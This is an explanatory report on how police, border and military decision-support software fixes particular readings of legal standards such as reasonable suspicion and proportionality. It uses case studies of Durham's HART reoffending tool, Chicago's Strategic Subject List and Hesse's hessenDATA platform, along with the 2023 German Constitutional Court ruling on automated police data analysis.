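# How security AI systems encode legal judgements, and what this does to human oversight

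## How a legal judgement gets built into software

Police forces, border agencies, armed forces and foreign ministries use software to score people, flag travellers, match faces and recommend actions. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person formally takes. Many of these decisions are legal ones. An officer may search someone only on certain grounds, and a commander may attack only certain people and objects, so the people who build their software must decide beforehand what counts as grounds for suspicion, or who counts as a fighter. Encoding means fixing one such reading of a law in software, whether or not the builders intend to. The system then applies that reading to every case it processes, and the officer using it may not know that anyone chose that reading.

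### Rules and open standards

A legal judgement is a decision about whether a legal category or standard applies to the facts of a particular case. Some categories leave far more to decide than others. A speed limit of 50 is a fixed rule. The legislature has decided nearly everything in advance, so applying the rule only requires measuring a car's speed and comparing two numbers. "Drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions" is an open standard. Whoever applies it has to find out what the conditions were (rain, a school nearby, an empty road at four in the morning), decide which of them matter, weigh them, and compare the result with what courts have previously treated as reasonable. Two careful people can apply the standard to the same facts and disagree. Lawmakers who choose a standard accept this because they cannot list every situation in advance, and so leave part of the decision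 to whoever handles the case.

Fixed rules are also unclear in some cases. The standard example in legal theory is a rule against vehicles in a park, which the philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated in 1958. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a margin where a judge must choose whether they apply. Fuller replied with the example of a truck that some citizens want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Decision Science News explains that, if the rule is read according to its purpose, it doesn't cover the truck, which poses no risk comparable to that of ordinary traffic. Later writers added ambulances and other difficult cases.

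The difference between rules and standards is one of degree. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) summarises an influential version of this idea, law professor Harry Surden's "variable determinacy thesis". It places laws on a spectrum according to how predictably officials apply them. Personal income tax is near the predictable end because officials have little leeway in applying it, which makes it a fair candidate for software.

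The standards that matter most in security work require a lot of judgement. One is reasonable suspicion, which an officer must have before stopping, searching or investigating someone. Its wording differs between legal systems. American courts look for specific facts that the officer can articulate, while police in England and Wales need reasonable grounds for suspecting that a search will turn up, for example, stolen goods. The officer needs more than a hunch but doesn't need proof, and whether the facts are enough depends on the case.

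International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three further standards. Under the duty of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at military targets. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but lawyers still disagree about what that involves. Under the duty of proportionality, attackers must hold back if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. No treaty gives a number for "excessive", and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Under the duty of precautions, attackers must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also take feasible steps to verify a target and limit harm, though "feasible" is open to interpretation.

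### Four places where an interpretation can sit

A program needs a definite value at each step, such as a number, a category, or a yes or no. To apply an open-ended legal standard in software, people have to replace its vague words with definite values, which they can do in four places.

A legal judgement is easiest to find in software when it is a written rule. Suppose a customs agency's programmers write a rule that flags any passenger who paid cash for a one-way ticket less than 48 hours before departure. The agency has taken a view on what makes a traveller suspicious. A lawyer who obtains the rule can challenge it, for example by asking why the cutoff is 48 hours or whether it should apply to someone flying to a funeral.

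Many systems contain no such line, because their developers train a model to find patterns in past examples. The data then contains the legal interpretation, starting with the labels that people attach to the examples. Suppose a police force trains a model on past street searches and labels a search "justified" if it ended in an arrest. The legal question is whether the officer had grounds before the search, but the label records only whether an arrest followed. The features in the data need the same scrutiny, because some are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for a legal category, as a travel pattern might be for suspicion. A proxy can bring in information that the designers meant to leave out. Sullivan (2022), in *Law, technology, and data-driven security*, notes that deleting ethnicity from airline passenger records does not remove it from the analysis, since a model can infer it from postcodes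 or patterns of movement.

Such a model usually returns a number, such as a risk score or a confidence score expressing how likely the output is to be correct. Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case or permits an action. Say a border system scores passengers from 0 to 100. A threshold of 60 would flag two hundred people a day, and 75 would flag forty. The airport has enough officers to interview forty, so a manager picks 75. Nobody discussed the law, but this choice now determines which passengers the airport treats as suspicious, and the threshold will probably drop if the airport hires more staff.

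The last place a legal judgement can be built in is the interface, meaning what the user sees and can enter. A strike-planning screen might have a box for expected civilian deaths that turns green for any figure under five. Proportionality is a comparison between civilian harm and military advantage, but this screen has no box for the advantage or for how unsure the planner is about the death estimate. A conscientious officer can still consider both, but must do so while the green box suggests the strike is acceptable, and has nowhere to record the reasons.

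Working systems tend to combine several of these, as does Cerberus, a British border tool that turns passenger data into risk scores for staff.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

All four invented examples involve standards that are open to interpretation. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* tests whether a plain rule, in this case a speed limit, is safe to encode. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented the paper at a Stanford conference in April 2013, and it later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. Hartzog taught law at Samford University, and the other three taught at the US Military Academy at West Point.

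The researchers took real driving data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on a commute of about an hour and paired it with a handmade dataset of realistic speed limits. Fifty-two programmers took part, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post about the paper on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Each worked alone and wrote a program that counted speed limit violations and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks to finish.

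One group had instructions to implement the "letter of the law" and another the "intent of the law". A third group received a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and a spoken explanation of the requirements.

All the programs worked from the same speeds and speed limits. Some issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. In *Can We Harness AI?*, a Boston University article on Hartzog's later work, Beyer (2023) reports 498 tickets from the letter-of-the-law group for the 66-minute drive and one from the intent-of-the-law group. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than ten miles per hour.

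Most of the choices behind this spread would not have looked like legal questions to a programmer. The largest was how to count offences. A police officer with a radar gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, whereas a sensor in the car produces a continuous stream of readings. If it takes one every second, a driver who stays slightly over the limit for five minutes has committed either one offence or three hundred, depending on whether the programmer treats consecutive readings as a single event. The programmers also had to decide whether a longer spell of speeding made the offence worse, and how much speeding to tolerate. Ars Technica reports that most officers let drivers go five or ten miles per hour over before they write a ticket, but the speed limit itself includes no such tolerance. On slopes the car crept above the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, so a program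 without a tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to comply.

Legislators left these questions open because they had never needed to settle them. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a later article by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), argues that lawmakers wrote such laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement would be expensive, patchy and tempered by an officer's discretion. When automation removes the cost and the officer, the same laws produce several hundred fines in an hour, on a route where a commuter might normally pass two police cars at most.

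The researchers caused part of the spread by giving different groups different instructions. This does not count for much against the result, because any agency that commissioned such a program would also have to choose between the letter and the intent of the law, or leave the choice to the contractor. In the experiment, that choice made the difference between one ticket and 498. A fairer objection is that the programmers were students without legal training, so the experiment shows little about how an experienced team with a budget for testing would do. The researchers recommended that the responsible legislature or police body draft a specification and test the software rigorously. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) records that they also warned at the conference against handing the coding to outside firms, because details that look minor need a decision by someone with rule-making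 authority. When they asked the students whether they would like to drive under the programs they had written, the students said no, except for one who was willing if she could build in a back door for herself.

People with legal training can still encode the same law differently. In an Australian experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants who already encoded legislation together each turned four sections of the country's Copyright Act into code, working alone for up to seven and a half hours. The sections contain the exceptions for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. On average, their code was 4.27% similar. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections of the Act, and the average rose to 57.64%. The first figure probably exaggerates the legal disagreement, because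 two people can express the same reading in differently defined terms and the comparison will count that as a difference. The second figure is better evidence of disagreement, because the coders still made different interpretive choices after agreeing on the key terms. However, the experiment had only three coders, and the two weeks covered different provisions.

Programs that encode the same law can be similar and still be wrong. Escher and colleagues tested correctness by giving fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code to turn into software, and recorded more than a hundred hours of their work. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The finished tools mostly gave wrong legal advice and mostly presented the law as stricter than it is. Including a law student did not prevent the errors, and the participants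 did not notice them. Escher and colleagues attribute the failure to training. The computer scientists reasoned within a closed set of rules, the law students considered context and purpose, and the pairs had no method for combining the two approaches. The participants were students in study sessions, but Escher and colleagues argue that real legal software is also often written by people with short deadlines and no cross-disciplinary training. For security uses, the tendency towards strictness is the most troubling finding, because an overly strict reading may lead to someone being searched or detained.

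### Two accounts of what encoding does

There are two ways to understand what went wrong in these experiments, and they lead to different remedies.

On the first account, legislatures and courts make the law, and code applies it, well or badly. Much of the Rules as Code movement works from this assumption. According to COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, the movement's supporters want governments to draft legislation and regulations in a form that computers can read and use. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes the movement's hope that machines might encode statutes with mathematical precision and so give clearer answers than judges, who have to interpret vague drafting and have their own biases. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) discusses programs meant to follow the tax code clause by clause, which should let a lawyer compare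 the text and the program side by side.

On this view, the program that produced the 498 tickets was simply a bad one. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a real case of a bad program. It charged welfare recipients with debts they did not owe, and people could call those debts false because they could check them against the law on welfare entitlement. The view suggests practical remedies: encoding only laws that are clear enough, putting lawyers on the team, and testing the result. But in the bankruptcy study, adding lawyers did not produce correct tools, which casts some doubt on this approach.

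On the second account, the coding itself makes legal norms. Three scholars have developed this thought in different directions.

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, is the closest of them to the first account. In "Technological Due Process" (2008), she argued that programmers inevitably alter policy when they translate it into code, and that the altered version then operates as a new rule. An American agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a draft and take public comments, but a programmer who creates one by accident does neither. Escher and colleagues retell the case of Colorado's benefits system, which asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in no statute, regulation or supporting document. Citron objects as much to the programmers' lack of authority to add a condition as to the inaccuracy. Her remedies are mostly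 procedural. She wanted agencies to open their code to inspection, record how a system reached each decision, and leave decisions that call for a standard to human beings.

Even a perfect translation of law into code would worry Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal philosopher who leads COHUBICOL. In what she calls "text-driven" law, a statute has no effect on anyone until somebody interprets it, and the person it is applied to can always propose a different interpretation. In "code-driven" law, the interpretation happens only once, when programmers write the code, before any cases have arisen. In her phrase, this freezes the future. It removes the interval between a norm and its application, which is where legal argument takes place. How much of that interval is lost depends on what people use the code for. *Research Study on Computational Law*, written by McBride and Diver for the same project,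 describes a spectrum of uses, from marking up legal documents so that machines can read their structure, through automated checks on the logic of draft rules, to special-purpose languages in which the digital version of a law comes first.

Gavin Sullivan, a legal scholar at Edinburgh, coined the term "infra-legalities" for a way of studying security that looks below the law, at the routine technical work of collecting, classifying and exchanging data, and treats that work as a form of regulation. He compares a watchlist with a machine-learning model. Officials nominate people for a watchlist under criteria that are often set out in law, and those people can often challenge the decision in court. A model used to find unknown risks in passenger records has no list of suspects and no fixed profile. It groups travellers by correlations in the data, and the groups shift as new data comes in.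 No official ever writes down what "risky" means, and Sullivan concludes that this leaves little scope for meaningful review by a human or a judge. His article proposes a research method and illustrates it with examples. He bases his conclusion on how such systems are built and doesn't measure how any of them performs.

Which account fits seems to depend on whether the law contains an answer independent of the code. Robodebt's victims could point to such an answer, but the West Point students could not, because no legislature had said whether ten consecutive readings above the limit make one offence or ten. Each student who picked a number was therefore filling a gap in the law, not mistranslating it. Many programs contain both kinds of decision. Surden, who moderated the session at Stanford, gave the example of the tax-preparation program TurboTax. He said its designers made a great many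 judgements in building it, and the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question. TurboTax is based on the tax code, but most of its users only ever see the designers' reading of it.

Standards as open as reasonable suspicion or excessive harm usually leave gaps of this kind. No statute gives the score at which suspicion becomes reasonable. The second account therefore better describes most of what happens when people encode these standards. But dropping the first account altogether would be a mistake. An open standard still rules some answers out, and a lawyer can argue in court that a system has got the law wrong only if there is a law outside the system to compare it with.

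### Oversight and contestability

If a system can contain a debatable reading of the law, someone needs to be able to dispute it. Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, question, override or stop a system's output. Contestability is the ability of an affected person, or someone acting for them, to challenge an output and the legal reading behind it. The institution that uses the system exercises oversight, generally before or during the action, while the affected person or their lawyer usually contests the output afterwards. Policy documents often treat oversight and contestability as the same thing.

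Hartzog and colleagues treat human review and appeals as separate safeguards in their proposals for automated policing. They want a human to review the conclusion if an agency automates the analysis of evidence, and an appeals process run by humans if it automates enforcement. Either safeguard can exist without the other. A border officer may be free to dismiss any flag on her screen, while the travellers she questions never learn that they were flagged. A driver may be able to contest an automatic fine before a judge even though no human reviewed it before it went out.

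How much either safeguard can do depends on which part of the system contains the legal interpretation. The officer who receives a flag can reject it for one traveller. She probably cannot change the threshold, may not know its value, and has no practical way to find out how somebody labelled the training data several years earlier. She oversees the output but not the legal interpretation that produced it. A traveller's lawyer is in a similar position unless a court orders the agency to disclose more.

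Human oversight is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Citron, whom Hartzog and colleagues quote, warned that this bias turns a program's suggestion into "a trusted final decision", and experiments have since tried to measure how often that happens. Sullivan adds that a human "in the loop" may contribute very little if they see only a simplified dashboard and cannot understand the model behind it.

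People who want to contest a decision face more mundane obstacles. They have to find out that a system was involved, and then they need time. At the Stanford conference, Surden cited automatic copyright takedowns on platforms such as YouTube, which often remove lawful videos, and said that appealing should be as easy as taking the material down. Hartzog and colleagues describe what happens when it isn't. Each case costs the government almost nothing, while the person rebutting an accusation spends hours on it, much like a caller working through a voicemail menu to reach a human operator.

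## A reoffending score used in custody decisions in Durham, England

When police in England arrest someone, a custody officer at the station decides whether to release the person, grant bail, hold them in custody, start a prosecution or deal with the offence outside court. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, worked with the University of Cambridge on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), software to inform this decision. HART forecast whether an arrested person would offend again within two years and rated them high, moderate or low risk.

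The rating mattered most for Checkpoint, a programme that Durham offered to some people instead of prosecuting them. Participants signed a four-month contract with conditions such as attending drug treatment or not reoffending, and those who kept to it avoided a criminal record. Only people rated moderate were eligible, according to Yeung and Harkens's legal critique *How do 'technical' design-choices … create constitutional dangers?* (2023). The Law Gazette reports the reasoning that there was no point in offering Checkpoint to people who weren't going to reoffend anyway, and that giving a future murderer a second chance would be a disaster.

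### How HART reached a rating

Much of the public information about HART comes from a master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016). Sheena Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice, and her supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes, had designed the model.

HART was a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, in this case 509. The software built each tree from a different random selection of past cases and predictors. Each tree used a series of questions about a person's record, such as their age at first offence, to reach a vote for high, moderate or low risk. HART then gave the person the rating with the most votes.

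The past cases were roughly 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. A case counted as high risk if, in the next two years, the person committed a serious offence such as murder, robbery, grievous bodily harm or any sexual or firearms offence. It counted as moderate risk if the person committed only lesser offences, and low risk if they committed none. Most of the 34 predictors described the person's criminal history. The others included age, gender, postcode area, a commercial profile of the neighbourhood, and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the person. HART took no account of the quality of these reports. People it rated high risk had 71 reports on average, compared with fewer than two for people it rated low risk.

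The designers made a legal choice when they used the word "offence" for labels that came from arrests. Yeung and Harkens argue that an arrest is not an acceptable proxy for a crime, since many arrests lead to no conviction and many crimes to no arrest. They think the force should have called HART an arrest predictor. Urwin's own case studies support their argument. She examined three people whom HART would have rated low risk and who then counted as serious offenders, which was the worst mistake the model could make. The authorities took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third. Some of the three may still have been guilty, but all of them counted in the data as dangerous people whom the model had missed.

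Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the designers had not used to build it. The rating was right in 62.8% of cases, down from an estimated 68.5% on the original data. Nearly half the people belonged in the moderate group, so a program that rated everyone moderate would have scored 48%. The high ratings were the least reliable. HART gave about 2,750 high ratings, and only 34% of the people who received one had a serious offence recorded against them in the next two years. Of all the people who had a serious offence recorded in that time, HART had rated 53% high.

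### What each mistake costs

Durham's police force decided that rating a future serious offender as low risk was worse than rating a harmless person as high risk. The designers built this preference into the model rather than simply maximising the number of correct ratings. Builders of random forests often do this by training the trees on extra examples of the outcome they most want to catch. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes calls the choice of which errors to avoid the real power of machine learning.

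The arithmetic behind such a choice is short. Suppose a system must either flag a person or not, and let p be the probability that the person will commit a serious offence. Flagging them is a mistake if they don't, which has probability 1 − p. Call the cost of this false alarm C(FP), for "false positive". Leaving them unflagged is a mistake if they do offend, which has probability p. Call the cost of this miss C(FN), for "false negative". If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging has the lower expected cost when

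(1 − p) × C(FP) < p × C(FN)

Adding p × C(FP) to both sides gives C(FP) < p × (C(FP) + C(FN)), so the rule is to flag the person when

p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

The threshold is 1/2 if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad (a ratio of 1:1), and 1/3 if a miss is twice as bad (1:2).

In an invented population of 1,000 arrested people, 100 have a 60% chance of committing a serious offence, 200 have a 40% chance, and 700 have a 10% chance. On average, 210 will commit one.

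| | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms | 40 | 160 |
| Misses | 150 | 70 |
| Total cost at 1:1 | 190 | 230 |
| Total cost at 1:2 | 340 | 300 |

The lower threshold catches 80 more offenders and wrongly flags 120 more people. Each threshold gives the lower weighted total of mistakes under the ratio used to set it. Picking the threshold with the fewest mistakes is also a choice of ratio, because it uses 1:1, which counts both kinds of mistake equally.

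HART had three ratings and counted votes instead of estimating a probability, so the formula does not describe it exactly, but the preference still shows in the results. If the force had flagged only people who were more likely than not to commit a serious offence, over half of those rated high should have gone on to commit one. The actual share was 48.5% in the data used to build the model and 34% in 2013.

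No dataset contains the right ratio. A false alarm harms the arrested person, who may lose the chance to avoid prosecution, and a miss harms a future victim. Someone has to decide how much of one harm is acceptable to prevent the other, and in most of criminal law, legislatures and courts make that decision. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt because the law accepts that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. If a wrongful conviction were ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula would put the threshold for conviction at a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%.

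Yeung and Harkens argue that the presumption of innocence requires police tools to err in the suspect's favour, and that HART did the opposite without its designers acknowledging the conflict. Their argument is strongest for their main example, detention before trial. It is weaker for Checkpoint, because someone who doesn't get a place can still have a trial, where the presumption applies in full.

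They also object that the weighting did not suit the programme, and this is harder to answer. Only people rated moderate could join Checkpoint, so confusing high with low, the mistake the force feared most, made no difference to who could join. The dangerous mistake for Checkpoint was to rate a future serious offender moderate. Urwin's figures for 2013 imply about 726 such cases, compared with 108 in which HART rated a future serious offender low. Those 726 cases made up 9.6% of the moderate group, not much less than the 11.9% rate of future serious offending among all the custody events. Urwin's claim that the force could be 98% sure of avoiding the worst error applies only to the low ratings.

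### Postcodes and neighbourhood profiles

Two of the predictors, the first part of the postcode and a Mosaic category, came from the person's address. Mosaic is a product of the data company Experian that sorts households into social types. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* lists some of the types, including "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers". Experian described Low Income Workers as "heavy TV viewers" and gave Terrence and Denise as examples of typical names.

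Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, calls the profiles racist. It also quotes a 2017 study of HART that described a possible feedback loop, in which police concentrate on the postcodes with the highest forecasts and arrest more people there, and those arrests train the next version of the model. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* reports that the force was removing some of the postcode data.

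Urwin answered that a force can leave out any predictor if it accepts some loss of accuracy, and that a model trained on biased decisions reflects a bias that already exists. She added that racial bias might be less of a problem in Durham, where 97% of the people arrested were white. Class bias remains a concern, because the profiles also sort people by income and housing. Yeung and Harkens point out that English administrative law requires officials to base decisions on relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. An officer who refused someone a place on Checkpoint because of their neighbours' television habits would struggle to defend the decision in court. With HART, it would be difficult even to establish that this had happened, because the trees combined the profile with 33 other predictors.

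### Departing from the rating

In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018) write that custody officers were free to disagree with HART and "must apply their own judgement", partly because HART used only Durham's own records and an officer might know about offences elsewhere in the country. But if only a moderate rating made someone eligible for Checkpoint, an officer who thought a high rating was wrong could disagree with it and still be unable to offer a place. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, also found that tools like HART came with little structured guidance on how officers should combine the output with their own assessment.

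In autumn 2016, the officers made their own forecasts for 888 custody events without seeing HART's, and the forecasts matched 56% of the time. HART rated 15% of cases high risk, while the officers rated 6% high risk. They gave a high rating to only about one in ten of the cases that HART rated high. The officers rated nearly two-thirds of cases moderate risk, and Urwin suspected that they were avoiding the extremes for fear of being wrong.

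A later comparison followed people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. HART was barely more accurate than the officers it was supposed to help. That is a fairer criticism than Fair Trials' claim that it did no better than flipping a coin, since a random guess among three ratings would be right only a third of the time. HART had a larger lead in its low-risk ratings, which were correct 78.8% of the time, against 66.5% for the officers.

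Because the gain in accuracy is so small, much of the case for HART rests on consistency and openness. Custody officers also trade false alarms against misses, but each does so privately and in their own way. HART applied one trade-off to everyone, and its designers wrote down what it was. In a passage that Yeung and Harkens quote, Oswald and colleagues call the model "a real example of a value-judgement built into an algorithm". Yeung and Harkens's own work supports this defence. They studied HART, the London police's Gangs Matrix and a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and could find public information about how errors were weighted only for HART.

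However, the public could debate the weighting only after the force had chosen it. Fair Trials says it isn't clear that the people affected ever learned that an algorithm was involved. Publishing the whole model would not have helped them much, because it contained more than 4.2 million decision points. Oswald and colleagues proposed a checklist for police forces, ALGO-CARE, which asks them to justify any extra caution about misses and to consider how to notify people.

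### Chicago's list and maps of future crime

From 2013, the Chicago police department's Strategic Subject List used a single score to rank people by their risk of being involved in gun violence, whether as the shooter or the victim. In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared the 426 people on an early version with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suggested that some had used the list, which was intended partly to protect people, to look for suspects after a shooting. The department abandoned the list in 2019.

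Place-based prediction, which Marciniak (2022) distinguishes from forecasts about individuals, identifies likely locations of crime. The American program PredPol, for example, marked squares 500 feet across for officers to patrol. In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012), the law professor Andrew Ferguson argued that such a forecast could not by itself justify stopping someone inside the square, because reasonable suspicion has to concern a particular person. But American courts already let officers count a "high-crime area" as one factor among several, and Ferguson expected them to treat a forecast similarly. He compared it to an informant's tip, which an officer has to corroborate. Peering into parked cars might justify a stop in a square marked for car theft, even if it would not on an ordinary street. This would leave everyone in the square with less protection against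 being stopped, so Ferguson wanted courts to examine the data and method behind a forecast before giving it weight. Scores like HART's are about individuals, but they still describe what happened on average to similar people, as Kent and colleagues note, rather than what this person has done.

### Police prediction in Britain after HART

Accounts differ on when Durham used HART. Kent and colleagues give 2018 to 2021, while Thompson reports that the force stopped in September 2020. Figures obtained by Fair Trials show 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, including about 3,300 high ratings. Officers could not see the ratings during at least part of 2016, so the total overstates how many people HART could have affected. The force said it stopped because constantly updating the model and meeting the ethical and legal requirements for its use took too many resources.

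Other British forces have continued with prediction. Amnesty International UK, in *Automated Racism* (2025), counted 32 forces that had used tools to forecast crime by place and 11 that had used tools to make predictions about individuals. In August 2025, the government announced plans to have a national crime-forecasting map running by 2030. All 43 forces in England and Wales assess registered sex offenders with the Active Risk Management System, which combines an officer's judgement of 11 factors with a statistical score. The EU's ban on some kinds of crime prediction does not apply to these forces.

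National oversight has not kept up with these tools. Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025), in *RUDI*, describe police forces developing algorithms by exploration because they have no national guidance. Kent and colleagues, a group of academics and police staff, think an imperfect tool is often better than unaided judgement, but they want a national body to evaluate tools independently and set minimum standards. They are also concerned about DASH, a questionnaire that officers use with victims of domestic abuse. Its designers meant it to structure a conversation about risk, but the grade it produces is now used as a forecast and determines who gets specialist support. One study found that officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance.

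## German police data platforms and the Constitutional Court

In 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on what a law must contain before police may run automated analysis on their own records. The main case concerned hessenDATA, the police platform in Hesse, the state around Frankfurt. Hesse bought the underlying program, Gotham, in 2017 from Palantir, an American company that also makes military targeting software. Unlike HART, which rated people, hessenDATA joins records from separate police systems and shows connections between them. The legal judgement therefore lies mainly in which records the platform joins, what officers may search for, and who may search.

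### What a search brings together

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes the platform largely from what Hesse's interior ministry told the judges. Three databases fed it automatically. POLAS holds law enforcement records, and CRIME-ST holds data that police keep for future investigations. ComVor is the case management system, where officers record their daily work, including complaints, traffic accidents and the names of witnesses. The platform updated its copies at regular intervals so that deletions in the databases carried over.

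Police also used the platform to analyse internal messages, the contents of seized phones, and phone records, including lists of the phones that had connected to a particular mast. A request for such a list returns around 100,000 pieces of data, and police in Hesse could access two years of these lists. Officers could request records from other states, federal agencies or foreign police, and could add social media data with a court order. The platform had no direct internet connection and used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

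Suppose a detective is investigating a gang that blows up cash machines, and enters the number plate of a car seen near one of the machines. The platform searches the databases together and might show that the car's owner once reported a burglary, and that a witness to the burglary was a suspect in an earlier cash machine case. Both facts were already in police files, but nobody had connected them. The connection may be a lead, or the owner and the witness may just be neighbours.

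Officers could open hessenDATA from any police workstation in Hesse, but only after special training. Each belonged to a user group with its own access rights. According to the ministry, 2,099 people had access, and police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year.

### How much danger is enough?

Hesse's 2018 law gave police two grounds for using the platform. In about 2,000 cases a year, they used it to avert a danger to certain protected interests, such as someone's life. In the other 12,000, they used it earlier, as a precaution to prevent serious offences. A precautionary search takes in data on many people who are not suspected of anything. The legal question was how serious the feared crime had to be, and how concrete the signs of it, before police could run such a search. The law required only a "justified individual case" and a link to a list of serious offences.

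That left the police and the ministry to decide much of the answer. A general rule in Hesse's police law allowed officers to reuse data for a new purpose only if the data gave them a specific basis for further investigation. The ministry told the court that one could never rule out a record's relevance. It added that nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because having a record there made them involved. On that reading, every search could include a witness to a car accident, and the protection for people who were not suspects had almost disappeared.

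The police were stricter than the law required in deciding when to search. They started from an offence that had been committed, or that facts gave them reason to suspect, and asked whether similar offences would follow. But for certain fields of crime, they always assumed that more offences were imminent. They also treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every search. User groups limited what each officer could see, but the law did not specify those limits.

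Hesse's government argued for the platform when it proposed the 2018 law. It said that warning signs went unnoticed because police data sat in separate systems with different users and purposes. It cited the murders that the neo-Nazi group NSU had committed across Germany, which had exposed problems with the flow of information. It later told the court that investigators of terrorism and organised crime faced so much data, in so many formats, that conventional searches could not find what they needed, especially under time pressure. The judges accepted that automated analysis could produce useful intelligence that less intrusive methods could not produce equally well.

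n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) mentions solving murders and child abuse among the things Palantir's software can do. However, the 14,000 cases are a count of uses and not of crimes prevented. The power before the court also covered only prevention, so solved murders are at best indirect evidence for it.

GFF, a German civil rights organisation that brings test cases, filed the Hesse complaint with three other groups. A second complaint challenged Hamburg's law, which had nearly the same wording, although Hamburg's police had never used the power. The complainants in both cases argued that the laws interfered disproportionately with "informational self-determination", a person's constitutional right to decide how others use their data. They also argued that people had no effective legal protection against the analysis.

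### The ruling of 16 February 2023

The Bundesverfassungsgericht reviewed only the threshold for precautionary searches, because it found the other complaints insufficiently substantiated. It did not decide whether the laws provided enough transparency or enough safeguards against errors by AI. It began its review of the threshold by distinguishing two intrusions.

The principle of purpose limitation restricts how police may reuse data. A woman who reports a burglary gives police her details so that they can find the burglar, and they need a new justification to use those details in a drugs investigation. The same authority may generally reuse data as a lead for the same task and to protect the same interests. Police may use the data for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. Stricter rules apply to data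 from bugged homes and remote searches of computers.

The other intrusion comes from the new knowledge that analysis produces. By combining records, police can build profiles of a person's movements, behaviour and relationships that they could not assemble by hand. Purpose limitation dates from a time when people read the files, and their time limited what they could find out. Because police use the platform to overcome that limit, the court required a further justification for the analysis itself.

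The strength of the justification required depends on the data and the method. The intrusion is more serious when police include more data, especially data on uninvolved people, and when more officers have access. It is less serious when police add files by hand for each search instead of loading them automatically, or when they leave out biometric data. The mildest method is looking up a known name and listing the matches. An open search for statistical oddities is much more intrusive, because the suspicion comes from the data and not from anything police already knew about a person. A map of dangerous places is usually less intrusive than results about individuals. A machine's assessment of how dangerous someone is, which is roughly what HART produced, is particularly intrusive. The court also gave some weight, in the police's favour, to the fact that a search takes seconds and has no consequences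 for people whose data does not match.

It then tied the grounds for a search to the seriousness of the intrusion:

| Intrusion caused by the analysis | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interest is particularly weighty |
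| No more revealing than slow work by hand | Purpose limitation may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts. These facts must at least indicate what type of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and which people are involved, so that police can aim the measure mostly at them. Evidence that a named man has bought explosives and talked about attacking a festival this summer would probably meet the test, but the general experience that burglars tend to reoffend would not.

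The judges were worried that self-learning systems can refine police search profiles or create new ones, moving away from what people programmed. Officials may then be unable to check the results. Police may use these systems only with special procedural safeguards, and a law that allows analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude self-learning systems. The judges also noted that fixed programs can be too complex to scrutinise, and that software from private companies or foreign states could let third parties manipulate or obtain data unnoticed.

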